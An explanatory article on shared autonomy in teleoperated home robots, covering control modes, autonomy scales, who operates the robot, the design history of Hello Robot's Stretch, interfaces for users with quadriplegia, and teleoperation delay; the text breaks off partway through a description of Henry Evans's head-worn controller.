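# Shared autonomy and human supervision in teleoperated home robots, and why simple designs become more autonomous

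## What a teleoperated home robot is and who controls it

A teleoperated home robot does physical work in a house or apartment while a person steers or watches it, either from the same room or over the internet. Most are mobile manipulators, which have a base that rolls or walks and at least one arm, so they can go to an object, pick it up and carry it somewhere else. Stretch, from the American company Hello Robot, has wheels and a single telescoping arm, while NEO, from 1X Technologies, is a humanoid with two legs and two arms.

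Few of these robots depend entirely on a person or entirely on software. Shared autonomy covers any arrangement in which both contribute to a task. The balance can change after a robot goes on sale, because manufacturers keep updating the software. A robot drifts toward autonomy when the share of its functions and working minutes that need no human decision rises over time. Some argue that robots with a simple, human-controlled design are especially likely to drift this way. Testing this claim requires clear terms for who controls what, and when.

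### Why homes are hard for robots

Few people would rearrange their home for a robot the way engineers can arrange a factory floor around one. Matei Ciocarlie, a professor of mechanical engineering at Columbia University, regards the home as the extreme case of an unstructured environment, according to 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting. Chairs get moved, children leave toys in the hallway, and a cat may walk under the robot's reaching arm. A route or rehearsed movement that worked in the morning may therefore fail in the evening.

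Household objects can also be hard to handle. Unlike a mug, a towel changes shape when a gripper closes on it, so the software has to work out how the cloth is lying after every grasp. This is why DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, ranked folding a single towel among the trickiest tasks in robotics. Glassware requires a precise grip because it slips if held too loosely and breaks if held too tightly. NEO's hands have touch sensors and can regulate their force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that such hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

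Homes also differ from one another, so practice in one helps only so much in the next. Sunday, an American company that makes a home robot called Memo, describes a "generalization gap", in which extra training on data from particular environments makes a model more reliable in those environments but improves it much less in unfamiliar ones. The company tries to close this gap by first training the model on much broader data, and it reports a 99.1% success rate at folding laundry in homes the model had never encountered.

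That is a high figure for a forgiving task. In Business Insider reporting summarized by 凤凰网科技, the roboticist Ayanna Howard pointed out that dropping a garment usually doesn't damage it. The robot can also stay in one place while a person brings it the laundry. Success at folding is therefore weak evidence that a robot can do a task such as carrying a full cup past a toddler.

### From camera image to movement

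Human control is one way to cope with this variety, since a person can recognize an unfamiliar cup on an unfamiliar table at a glance. Suppose an operator (whoever is controlling or supervising the robot at a given moment) wants it to pick up that cup.

The cycle begins when the robot's cameras capture an image. NEO has two cameras that record 90 frames a second, or about one every 11 milliseconds, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). The robot compresses the image and sends it to the operator's screen or headset. The operator sees that the gripper is a little too far to the right and pushes a joystick to move it left. The interface converts the push into a command, for example a speed of 5 centimeters per second to the left, and sends it to the robot. A computer on the robot calculates how fast each joint must turn to produce that movement. The motors turn, sensors in the joints measure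 the result, and the next image shows the operator where the gripper is.

Each of these steps takes time. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to what they see, and compression and transmission add to that. If the whole loop takes half a second and the gripper moves at 10 centimeters per second, it travels 5 centimeters before a correction takes effect, which is enough to knock the cup over. Operators can compensate by moving slowly, or by making a short movement and waiting to see the result.

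The operator must also control many movements with few inputs. A degree of freedom is one independent way a robot can move, such as bending one joint or moving the base in one direction. A simple joystick controls two or three degrees of freedom at a time, while a single NEO hand has 22, not counting the arm, legs and head. Either the operator wears a device that tracks the whole hand, or the joystick controls one group of joints at a time, or software fills in the movements the operator doesn't specify.

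### Three ways to fetch a cup

In direct teleoperation, a person commands every movement of the robot. To fetch an object from the kitchen, the operator drives the base there, lines up the arm, closes the gripper, lifts the object, and drives back. Onboard computers still translate the commands into motor currents, and a safety layer may limit or stop a movement, whoever is in command. But the software never chooses where to go or what to grasp.

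In shared control the person's command and the software's command jointly determine the same movement. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the common formula, a weighted sum:

u_final = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_AI

Here u_human is the person's command, u_AI is the software's, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the software's share. Suppose the operator pushes the gripper straight ahead at 10 centimeters per second. The software has inferred that the cup is the target and would move the gripper left at the same speed. With α at 0.3, the gripper moves forward at 7 centimeters per second and left at 3, so it curves toward the cup while the operator still feels in control.

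In supervised autonomy, the robot does the task by itself while a person approves, watches or takes over. The operator asks for the cup, perhaps confirms on a screen which one, and then watches. If the robot reaches for a vase instead, the operator stops it. An intervention is any moment when a person corrects, stops or takes over from a robot acting by itself.

Researchers use the terms "shared autonomy" and "shared control" loosely. Farhadi and colleagues treat "shared autonomy" as the newer name for shared control, so a paper with either phrase in its title may be about blended commands, supervision, or both.

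A single robot can also use different modes within one errand. Driving down a hallway is fairly well understood, much more so than grasping an odd-shaped cup, so a designer may let the software drive the base to the table under supervision, hand the arm to the operator for the grasp, and then let the software drive back. Farhadi and colleagues call this mode-switching. Control passes from one party to the other at a clear boundary in the task. They distinguish it from parallel schemes, in which both act at once on separate degrees of freedom. For example, the person might position the gripper while the software controls its angle and grip force.

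### Scales of autonomy

Researchers have tried for decades to put such arrangements in order. The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles when they published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Their ten levels run, in paraphrase, as follows:

1. The person makes all the decisions and leaves only the execution to the computer.
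2. The computer helps by listing options.
3. The computer lists options and suggests one.
4. The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports afterward.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
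9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if it determines that the person should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

The scale is most useful for supervised autonomy, where an inattentive operator leaves a level 5 robot standing still but a level 6 robot goes ahead. It is much less useful for telling direct teleoperation from shared control, because it ranks how decisions are made and reported and doesn't cover movements that combine the operator's commands with the robot's.

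Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the idea in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split a task into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. For the cup, these are roughly capturing the images, working out which object is the cup and whether it is full, choosing a grasp, and moving the arm. A robot might be highly automated in the first two and leave the last two to the operator. They advised designers to choose levels first by their effect on the people involved, such as workload and complacency, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors.

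Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers adapted this work to robots in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014). They define ten levels, from manual operation to full autonomy, according to who senses, who plans and who acts. Direct teleoperation is near the bottom. Assisted teleoperation, in which the robot can step in to avoid an obstacle, is just above it. At one of the middle levels, which fits many current home robots, the robot does the task itself and asks a person for help when it gets stuck. Beer and colleagues class this as a form of shared control, but it is supervised autonomy by the definitions above.

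A single number on any of these scales leaves out much about how a robot is controlled. A robot that drives by itself but relies on an operator for every grasp has no single level, and an average would describe neither its driving nor its grasping. A level also doesn't record how often people intervene or how much harm a mistake would do. A robot folding towels and one carrying hot tea may both act without asking for approval, but a mistake with the tea could do more harm. To judge whether a robot has become more autonomous, it is more informative to measure how many minutes of each function still need a human decision. The scales also refer to "the human" as though only one person were involved.

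### Who the operator is

At least three kinds of people could control a robot in a home. One is a resident, a person who lives where the robot works. Some residents steer a robot because they cannot easily move themselves. The research that Farhadi and colleagues survey includes a robotic arm that people command with a joystick or a sip-and-puff device, which reads breaths through a straw. A resident usually sees the cup directly, knows which cupboard sticks, and bears the consequences if the tea spills.

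A caregiver may be a relative or a paid helper, in the house or elsewhere. Caregivers know the resident, unlike strangers, but their aims can differ from the resident's. For example, a daughter who steers the robot from her office may not want it to ever bring her father a beer.

A remote worker is usually an employee or contractor of the company behind the robot. *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that 1X plans to let NEO owners book a company operator to guide the robot through a chore it does not yet know. Remote workers get more practice than any resident could, but they see only what the cameras show, may never have visited the home, and answer to an employer. One robot can have all three kinds of operator in an afternoon, so the operator is a role rather than a fixed person.

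### The robot's autonomy and the person's

In this field, the word autonomy is used of both robots and people. A robot's autonomy is its capacity to sense, plan and act without outside control, while a person's autonomy is the ability to decide how to live and to act on those decisions. A more autonomous robot can give a person more autonomy. If it can fetch a drink by itself at three in the morning, a resident with limited movement no longer has to wake anyone. It can also reduce the resident's autonomy, for example by following a schedule that the resident did not choose and cannot easily change.

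Making a robot less autonomous does not guarantee the resident more autonomy. When a remote worker directly teleoperates the robot, the robot makes no choices, and the resident may make none as well. Describing a home robot as "human-controlled" is therefore incomplete without specifying which person controls it.

Farhadi and colleagues argue that the user should lead the team by setting goals, making decisions at critical points and monitoring the robot, without needing to issue continuous commands. On that view, people can give up the joystick and keep their autonomy, provided the robot remains predictable and yields when they intervene. The researchers also warn that systems which often override a user's input without clear justification cause frustration and erode trust. They favor adjustable autonomy, in which the level of assistance changes with the user's instructions, the task or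 signs of fatigue. It then matters a great deal who adjusts that level, because when a caregiver and a manufacturer are also involved, it may not be the resident.

### Home robots in December 2026

Companies have announced many more home robots with arms than they have delivered. The most substantial recent evidence of use in homes concerns Memo, which Sunday placed in 20 homes in the fall of 2026, chosen from the waiting list for its test program. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports, based on the company's announcement, that Memo carried out 121 folding sessions over several weeks and handled 1,860 garments, with no teleoperation for 99.8% of the task time. Interventions lasted less than three minutes on average. If each garment took two minutes, a figure assumed here only for scale, Memo folded for 62 hours with about seven minutes of teleoperation. Memo therefore works mainly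 under supervised autonomy, at least for laundry. The 99.8% may include time when someone was watching the robot without controlling it.

NEO has drawn far more orders, with 10,000 in the first five days at $20,000 each or $499 a month. 1X promised the first deliveries for 2026. In April it was giving its own staff priority for new units so that they could test them at home. In early November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described the robot as upcoming. 1X intends NEO to do basic tasks by itself, such as fetching items, and to use remote operators for chores it has not learned. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* noted that the company had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch.

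Cheaper and simpler machines are also on the market or close to it. Isaac 1, a $7,999 wheeled robot from Weave Robotics, works mostly on its own, and a remote operator can help with tricky tasks (Popa, 2026, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*). In August, Weave expected to begin deliveries before the end of the year. Tuesday Labs, a New York company, presented its counter-height Voxel Series-1 in October. The robot waters plants and sweeps up crumbs, partly on its own and partly by teleoperation (Eberhardt, 2026, *Tuesday Labs debuts "droid butler" Voxel*). The Nori A3 costs $1,688, but its owners have to teach it their chores. A second batch of 100 robots is planned (Ghoshal, 2026, *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*).

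*Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reported in October that another San Francisco company is counting on humanoids to provide a cleaning service. Tesla is further from putting robots in homes. It now aims to deliver its Optimus humanoid to customers in late 2027, and *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) listed the hands, durability and AI as the remaining obstacles.

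## What a minimalist design leaves to the person, and what happened to Stretch

A minimalist design keeps a robot's joints, mass, sensors and onboard decision-making to the minimum its job requires. Engineers can simplify the hardware by using few joints and sensors, and the software by leaving most decisions to a person. These choices are separate, so a robot with simple hardware can still make many decisions itself.

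The clearest example is the Roomba, iRobot's vacuum cleaner, which has a small round body and no arm but cleans floors without an operator. iRobot began selling it in 2002 and had sold more than a million by late 2004. In *The Design of Stretch*, Kemp, Edsinger and colleagues (2021) attribute this partly to a compact, cheap body whose sensors and computer matched a single task. NEO, by contrast, has dozens of joints but depends on a person's decisions when a remote worker guides it through a chore.

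Stretch is a useful test of how the two kinds of minimalism interact. Its makers modeled its body on the Roomba and changed both its hardware and software over four generations.

### Why Stretch has a telescoping arm

Charlie Kemp, a co-founder of Hello Robot, previously worked at Georgia Tech with the PR2, a research robot that cost about $400,000 and weighed 220 kilograms. The robot helped Henry Evans, who is paralyzed and cannot speak, stay comfortable for hours without a caregiver constantly beside him. Ten years later, according to *Ex-Googler’s Startup Comes Out of Stealth With Beautifully Simple, Clever Robot Design* (Ackerman and Guizzo, 2020), Kemp was frustrated that such robots still hadn't reached the people who needed them. Size was one obstacle. Maya Cakmak, a robotics professor at the University of Washington, needed a truck and a lift to move her PR2.

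The first Stretch, the RE1, weighed 23 kilograms and cost $17,950 when it went on sale in 2020. To keep the weight and price down, the designers used as few motors as they could, since every motor adds weight, wiring and cost. Stretch has a vertical mast, a lift that travels up and down it, and a horizontal arm that extends like a telescope. On a flat floor, only the lift works against gravity. In a conventional robot arm, which is a chain of rotating joints, the motors near the shoulder have to hold up everything beyond them. Stretch's batteries and three of its four main motors sit in the base, which keeps the center of gravity low and makes the robot less likely to tip over.

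A light robot still tips more easily than a heavy one. In the simplest model that Kemp and colleagues use, the heaviest load the arm can hold is

m_payload = m_robot · d_robot / d_payload

Here m_robot is the robot's mass, d_robot is the horizontal distance from its center of mass to the wheel it would tip over, and d_payload is the distance from that wheel to the load. Halving the robot's mass halves the load it can hold, and so does doubling the reach. A fuller version of the equation for the three-wheeled base predicted that the RE1 would begin to tip at 3.47 kilograms with the arm fully extended. When the researchers pulled down on the gripper with a force gauge, the robot began to tip at an average of 3.46 kilograms.

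With the force limits switched off, the arm could pull with more than 70 newtons, but the model predicts that a pull of about 24 newtons at a height of one meter would tip the robot over. Many drawers and cabinet doors open with less than 20 newtons, and the objects that people with disabilities most want a robot to fetch weigh less than 1.2 kilograms, so the design gave up strength that these tasks don't require.

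Stretch's gripper began as a hand-operated grabber, the kind people use to pick things up without bending. Kemp's lab bought ten of these for $13 to $34 each. Six lab members tried them on objects including a pill and a utensil, and the researchers turned one of the two favorites into a robotic gripper. According to *Stretch 2*, Hello Robot's page for the second model, the gripper's springs bend around an object, so it often succeeds even when it is only roughly aligned. This makes it easier for either a person or a program to aim.

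### What the simple body leaves to the operator

Each of Stretch's main movements takes the gripper along one straight line. The arm moves it in and out, the lift moves it up and down, and on the early models driving the base moves it left and right:

[x, y, z] = [q_arm, q_base, q_lift]

In this formula, x, y and z are the gripper's position, and each q is how far one part has moved. Extending the arm by 5 centimeters moves the gripper 5 centimeters straight outward. A conventional arm has to turn several joints together to move the gripper along the same line. The difference matters most to people who can give few commands. Evans told IEEE Spectrum (*Hello Robot Sets the Standard for Practical, Safe Home Robots*, 2026) that someone in his condition can control one or two joints at a time, if they are lucky.

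The simplicity that makes Stretch easy for Evans to steer can also make it easy to automate. The load on the arm and lift barely changes as they move, so an unexpected rise in motor current usually means that the robot has touched something. In July 2020 Stretch used this signal to open drawers by itself. It extended its arm until it touched the front of the drawer, lowered the arm until it touched the handle, and pulled back.

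In other respects, the early models created extra work, because removing a joint or a sensor can leave the operator with more to do. Their bases had two drive wheels and couldn't move sideways. To pick up a cup, the robot drove to the table with its arm retracted, turned in place, and reached out at a right angle to its direction of travel. Kemp and colleagues describe choosing where to stop and turn as a challenge for both human operators and software. If the cup was too far away after the turn, the robot had to reposition itself. The main camera also had to be aimed forward for driving and toward the gripper for grasping.

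### Four generations

Stretch changed little at first but a great deal later. The RE1's launch price and speed come from Crowe (2020), *Hello Robot’s Stretch aims to democratize mobile manipulation*, and the later figures come from Hello Robot's own *Stretch 2*, *Stretch 3* and *Stretch 4* (2026). Lidar sensors measure distances with laser light.

| | RE1 (2020) | Stretch 2 (by January 2023) | Stretch 3 (February 2024) | Stretch 4 (May 2026) |
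|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $17,950 | $19,950 | $24,950 | $29,950 |
| Mass | 23 kg | 23 kg | 24.5 kg | 46 kg |
| Degrees of freedom, with gripper | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Additional joints in the head | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Main cameras and lidars | One depth camera, one lidar in the base | One depth camera, one lidar in the base | Two depth cameras, one wide-angle camera, one lidar in the base | Two 3D lidars, two wide-angle cameras, one high-resolution camera, one depth camera at the wrist |
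| Top speed of base | 0.6 m/s | 0.3 m/s | About 0.3 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| Top speed of arm | Not listed | 0.3 m/s | About 0.35 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| Autonomous functions | Demonstration code for navigation, grasping, opening drawers and handing over objects | Similar demonstration code | Demonstration code and navigation software; one-click navigation and grasping under development | Mapping, navigation, self-charging with an optional dock; grasping as a demonstration |

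The speeds for Stretch 3 are estimates based on Hello Robot's statement that Stretch 4 is about twice as fast. The RE1's speed is less certain, because Crowe's figure is double what the company lists for the very similar Stretch 2. A wrist that adds two degrees of freedom was optional on the first two models and became standard on Stretch 3.

By mass and price, Stretch 4 is much less minimalist than its predecessors. It weighs twice as much as the RE1 and costs two-thirds more. In 2021 Kemp and colleagues listed Toyota's HSR, which is 43 centimeters wide and weighs 37 kilograms, among the larger robots that Stretch improved on. Stretch 4 is as wide as the HSR and heavier. But it has nine joints, counting the head, while Stretch 3 has ten. The designers removed the two joints that aimed the camera and installed sensors that cover nearly every direction at once.

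### Why Hello Robot added so much

Kemp said Stretch 4 was the company's most difficult robot to design. He and his colleagues feared "second-system syndrome", in which engineers load the successor to a simple product with every feature they left out of the original. The company had started out making minimalist robots, so "every time we added complexity it was an emotional challenge", he told IEEE Spectrum.

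Stretch 4 has an omnidirectional base, which Kemp and colleagues had rejected for the RE1 because it could require more motors and struggle with thresholds, rugs and cables. Manufacturers later developed suitable wheels for powered wheelchairs, and Hello Robot spent six months adapting the idea. Stretch 4 can move in any direction without turning first, which makes it easier to control, especially for beginners. The extra degree of freedom spares the operator some of the positioning work that the simpler base required.

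Safety was the main reason for the sensors. Edsinger, the company's chief executive, said current robots were "fairly blind and dumb about people" and often couldn't see a pet or child behind them (Wessling, 2026, *Hello Robot’s latest Stretch 4 is bigger, faster, and stronger*). He had first wanted to use many cheap cameras, as Tesla does. But he concluded that richer and more reliable data make a robot safer and more intelligent, so the company ended up closer to the robotaxi company Waymo, which combines cameras with lidar. In its launch announcement, Hello Robot contrasted this approach with "more minimalist, vision-only" designs elsewhere in the industry.

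The two lidars and two wide-angle cameras reduce blind spots, even when the arm is in use. Six laser sensors around the base detect cords, rugs and drop-offs. They cover more kinds of hazard than the RE1's four cliff sensors, which are described in Hello Robot's *Hardware User Guide*. The company made the new head rigid so that software can always locate the sensors relative to the arm and base, which it says simplifies autonomy.

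Hello Robot made Stretch taller because people in powered wheelchairs sit higher than the designers had allowed for, and Kemp wanted the robot to be dexterous around their heads. To keep the bigger machine portable, the company made the 13.6-kilogram battery pack removable.

The new software functions have more to do with other developers and longer trials. Hello Robot's *Meet Stretch 4* presents mapping, navigation and grasping as building blocks for applications. The grasping function uses a vision-language model, software that relates images to words. Self-charging makes long deployments possible, and Kemp's goal for the coming year was for people with severe mobility impairments to use the robot every day over long periods.

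Most of these explanations concern safety, comfort or convenience, but a lidar that detects a child behind the robot also locates walls for the navigation software. Parts that Hello Robot added for other reasons could therefore make its robot better prepared for autonomy.

### A person in the loop, by choice

"Being in control is a feature," Blaine Matulevich, an engineer at Hello Robot, said in *Is Silicon Valley ready to put robots in people's homes?* (2026). The company doesn't treat human control as a temporary substitute for better software, and it deliberately ships Stretch 4 with limited autonomy. The robot's simple body also keeps expectations low. Edsinger told Fortune (2026) that looking like a humanoid sets a standard a robot will struggle to meet.

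Hello Robot's idea of a human in the loop ranges from direct control to pure supervision, so Stretch could control nearly all of its own movements without violating that principle. The company has also promoted autonomy from early on. On its page for Stretch 2, it tells researchers that it "designed Stretch for autonomous operation". In 2024 Edsinger imagined an app store where users could download new skills, and said a robot that does laundry by itself was "now within reach" (Oitzman, 2024, *Stretch 3 from Hello Robot designed for open-source mobile manipulation*).

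Hello Robot intends for other organizations to supply much of that autonomy. Kemp would rather make the robot that developers of foundation models (large AI models that can serve many tasks) choose to work with than build such a model himself. Hello Robot publishes its code, and researchers keep adding to it. Hello Robot's *Stretch Community News* (2026) describes One RING, a navigation system from the Allen Institute for AI that works on several kinds of robot, including the RE1. A laboratory with an RE1 from 2020 can therefore give it new abilities without changing its body.

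### How to measure drift toward autonomy

As a robot becomes more autonomous, it performs more functions by itself and works more minutes without help, and the change in functions is easier to measure. Researchers can list the functions a set of chores requires, such as driving to a room, grasping an object and returning to the charger, and count how many the robot completes by itself. The result depends on how finely they divide the list. Splitting "driving" into mapping, planning and steering would make a robot that drives itself look more autonomous.

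Counting working minutes avoids this problem:

T = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here w is the share of working time that goes to each function, a is the fraction of that time that needs no human decision, and T is the robot's overall share. Suppose an errand takes three minutes of driving and seven of handling objects. T is 0 if a person controls everything, and rises to 30% if an update lets the robot drive itself.

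Now suppose the operator gets better at the handling and needs only three minutes. T rises to 50%, even though the robot has not changed. Such improvement is realistic. Keith Platt, who is quadriplegic and has a Stretch at home, first needed almost two hours to drink a protein shake with its help, and later only a few minutes. Comparisons over time should therefore use the same chores and report a for each function alongside the total.

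When a resident sends the robot to the kitchen, the resident chooses the destination, but the drive counts as autonomous if nobody has to approve or correct it. Researchers should count separately the minutes when someone must watch the robot and be ready to stop it, because they still take up that person's time. Hours on the charger don't count as work. Researchers should also record whether a function has worked only in a demonstration, comes ready to use, or is part of a resident's routine.

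### How far Stretch has drifted

The earliest baseline is a list of 19 tasks that Kemp and colleagues performed with the RE1 between February 2020 and June 2021, nearly all in real homes. For 13 of them, including watering plants and moving laundry from a dryer, an expert stood next to the robot and operated it with a game controller. The robot did the other six by itself. It opened drawers, wiped a nightstand, handed over an object, grasped objects, wrote on a whiteboard, and mapped a space before navigating to a chosen point.

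Six out of 19 is 32%, but these were selected demonstrations, and there is no matching list for Stretch 4. The list is more useful for showing that autonomous navigation and grasping already existed in 2020. Later models differed in how ready these features were for use. For Stretch 3, Hello Robot still described one-click navigation and grasping for remote operators as under development. Stretch 4 comes with mapping and navigation and can charge itself if the customer buys the dock, but grasping is still a demonstration feature.

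The functions that moved furthest toward autonomy thus mainly involve the base. People still largely control the arm in homes. Platt uses a voice-operated phone app to send Stretch to another part of the house. The robot drives there by itself, and Platt then takes direct control to handle objects. Other people in Hello Robot's home trials use the app to fetch water, close blinds and feed themselves. For a resident who spends most of an errand handling objects, autonomous driving would raise T only modestly. Hello Robot's launch material doesn't break down working minutes, so the actual figure is unknown.

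Stretch has therefore become more autonomous, but unevenly, and it started out more autonomous than its reputation as a human-controlled robot suggests. Its history also doesn't isolate the effect of a simple design, because Stretch gained its most usable autonomous functions in the same generation that doubled its mass and greatly expanded its sensors. Better software, more capable hardware and six more years of work could all have contributed.

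It is also too early to judge daily use by the public. Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Hardware Guide* states that the robot is for experienced researchers and lacks the certifications for general consumer use at home. Edsinger said the safety layer was still being built, and Kemp expected to need another version before selling an assistive product.

### Robots that record demonstrations

Several low-cost research robots also depend on people to steer them, but their designers do this to record demonstrations of chores and train software to imitate them. Jimmy Wu and colleagues built TidyBot++ (2024) to collect such demonstrations. Its base moves in any direction, and the operator controls the robot with a phone. After the researchers trained software on the demonstrations, the robot performed several household tasks by itself.

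YOR (2026) has an omnidirectional base, a vertical lift and two arms, and its parts cost less than $10,000. The basic version of XLeRobot puts two small arms on a household cart for roughly $660 in parts, and hobbyists can steer it with a game controller or a virtual reality headset. Stretch has only one arm, so a low price doesn't always mean fewer joints.

These projects use direct teleoperation to produce autonomy, and a successful policy reduces the need for the person who supplied the examples. Hello Robot equips its customers to collect data themselves, though it says it isn't gathering huge amounts of data in the hope that autonomy will follow. Stretch 4 comes with a pistol-shaped handle that attaches to a gripper, so a researcher can record movements by hand or use them to control a second robot.

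## Direct teleoperation: the person makes every movement

Under direct teleoperation, a robot can attempt any chore that its body allows and its operator can figure out, including chores that nobody has programmed. The operator supplies the judgment that household chores require, but has to command every movement through an interface, and most interfaces can command far fewer movements at once than the robot can make.

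### What each interface can command

The usual interface is a phone or web page that shows camera images next to a set of buttons, each of which typically moves one joint in one direction. People who can't use their hands can press the buttons with a cursor that follows their head or eyes, as Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues note in *Independence in the Home* (2023). A cursor presses only one button at a time, so the operator moves one joint at a time. The page has room for enough buttons to control every joint, but the screen gets in the way when the robot is wiping the operator's face.

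A head-worn sensor needs no screen. It measures how far the wearer has tilted or turned their head, and software converts the angles into speeds. The wearer can tilt and turn at the same time, so they can drive two joints at once.

In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) built fabric sleeves for people who cannot move their head reliably or would rather keep it free for looking around. The sleeves detect electrical activity in the forearm muscles, and some of this activity can persist after a spinal cord injury even when the hand doesn't visibly move. Software recognizes one attempted gesture per arm at a time, so the wearer can give at most two commands at once.

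A handheld virtual reality controller reports its position in three directions and its rotation about three axes, which makes six degrees of freedom per hand. Software then calculates the joint angles that put the robot's hand in the matching position. NEO's operators wear a headset and use controllers for hand movements, according to The Shortcut's *Neo 1X is a humanoid robot that’ll try to do the housework*. Each of NEO's hands has 22 degrees of freedom, far more than the 12 that two such controllers provide, so a designer might use one trigger to close all the fingers together, or track the operator's fingers individually. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously during a test run with a Wall Street Journal reporter.

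| Interface | Degrees of freedom at once | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons on a phone or web page | Usually 1 | A way to press or select a button, and a screen in view |
| Simple joystick | 2 or 3 | A hand or mouth that can move the stick |
| Head-worn sensor | 2 | Head movement in at least two directions |
| Muscle-sensing sleeves | Up to 2 | Detectable signals in the forearms, and regular calibration |
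| Headset with two tracked controllers | 12, plus triggers | Two working arms and hands |

The interfaces that control the most joints also require the most physical ability from the operator. Yang and colleagues note that virtual reality controllers remain largely inaccessible to people with quadriplegia. A remote worker can therefore steer a robot much more fluently than many of the residents who need one, which gives companies a practical reason to have a stranger operate it.

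### Switching modes

Stretch 3 has eight degrees of freedom, but a head-worn sensor can control only two at a time. Designers usually handle this with mode switching, in which the same input controls different joints in turn. Tilting the head might drive the base in one mode, raise the arm in another and close the gripper in a third.

To fetch a cup this way, the operator drives the robot to the table, switches to the arm to reach out, switches to the gripper to close it, switches back to the arm to lift the cup, and switches again to drive away. This takes four switches if everything goes well. On the early Stretch models, an operator who had stopped slightly to one side of the cup needed two more switches, one to drive the base into line and one to return to the arm.

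These switches take time and attention. In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016) interviewed daily users of the Kinova JACO, a robotic arm that attaches to a wheelchair, who named mode switching as a key problem. When the researchers measured able-bodied people using the arm, switching took about 17.4% of the execution time. The share could be larger for someone who finds it difficult to press the switch.

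An operator can also forget which mode is active. If tilting the head forward lowers the arm in one mode and drives the base in another, someone who means to lower a spoon may drive the robot into their knees.

One remedy is to let the software switch control modes. Herlant and colleagues used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard search method, to find the sequence of movements and switches that reaches the goal in the least time. If that sequence includes a switch at the robot's current position, the robot makes it automatically. The operator still commands the movement. This simple form of help significantly improved users' satisfaction.

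The method is harder to use on arms with more joints, because the number of positions to search grows very quickly. If each joint can take 100 positions, two joints have 10,000 combinations and six have a trillion. *LAMS* (2025), by Yiran Tao and colleagues, gives this as the reason the method is impractical for real arms with many joints, and uses a large language model to choose the mode instead. The software also needs some idea of what the person is trying to do, and an automatic switch at the wrong moment can cause the same confusion as a forgotten one.

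Better modes can help without any prediction. In *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the user sweeps the gripper around until it points at something and then moves it along that line. With conventional modes, a diagonal movement may require several switches. In a user study with three tasks, the researchers compared their system with conventional mode switching and a machine-learning method. Their system reduced completion times by 31%, pauses by 41% and mode switches by 33%.

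If switching takes only 17.4% of the time, eliminating it would save at most that much, with everything else unchanged. The larger saving in *Point and Go* suggests that its users also moved more directly or spent less time thinking, although the two studies used different tasks.

### Delay and stopping distance

A remote worker's round-trip delay is the time an image takes to arrive plus the time a command takes to travel back. The longer this delay, the farther a moving robot travels before it stops.

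Suppose a robot is driving at 0.3 meters per second when a toddler steps in front of it. The round-trip delay is 0.3 seconds, and the operator needs 0.5 seconds to notice the child, decide to stop and press the control. The distance the robot needs is

d_stop = v · (t_delay + t_reaction) + v² / (2b)

Here v is the robot's speed, t_delay is the round-trip delay, t_reaction is the operator's reaction time, and b is the robot's deceleration when braking. The first term is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 meters, so the robot travels 24 centimeters before the stop command arrives. Braking at 0.5 meters per second squared takes another 9 centimeters, for a total of 33 centimeters.

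A higher speed increases both the distance the robot travels before the command arrives and the distance it needs to brake. At 0.6 meters per second, the top speed of Stretch 4, these are 48 and 36 centimeters, for a total of 84. At half that speed, the total is 33 centimeters. A faster connection would remove only part of this distance, because even with no delay the slower robot would travel 15 centimeters during the operator's reaction time.

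Some operators make a short movement and then wait for the next image, a strategy called "move-and-wait". Sheridan and William Ferrell described it in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), a study of people operating a manipulator through an artificial delay. Each wait adds roughly one round-trip delay, so over twenty short movements, a 0.3-second delay adds about 6 seconds and a 3-second delay adds about a minute.

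Move-and-wait works because objects like cups stay where they are while the operator waits. A toddler or a cat may move during the wait, so a path that looked clear in the last image may be blocked by the time the next movement begins. The strategy therefore protects against the operator's own errors much better than against the movements of people or pets.

### A week with a head-worn controller

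Padmanabha and colleagues tested direct teleoperation in the home of Henry Evans, a 62-year-old who had earlier used the PR2. A stroke had paralyzed him, but he could still move his head and click a mouse button with his left thumb. For seven consecutive days in August 2023, he controlled a Stretch 2 with a head-worn sensor.

An earlier version of the device had worked well in the laboratory. In *HAT* (Padmanabha, Wang and colleagues, 2022), 16 able-bodied people and two with motor impairments used it to perform household tasks. They tilted their heads forward, backward and sideways, and changed modes by speaking. Evans cannot speak, and he can tilt his head only 17 degrees to either side, which was not enough for these controls. The researchers changed them so that he could nod, turn his head and click. At his suggestion, they also attached the sensor to an anti-snoring chin strap, because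 the strap stayed in place during muscle spasms.

Evans had three modes for moving the robot:

- **Drive:** nodding moved the base forward and backward, and turning his head rotated it.
- **Arm:** nodding raised and lowered the arm, and turning his head extended or retracted it.
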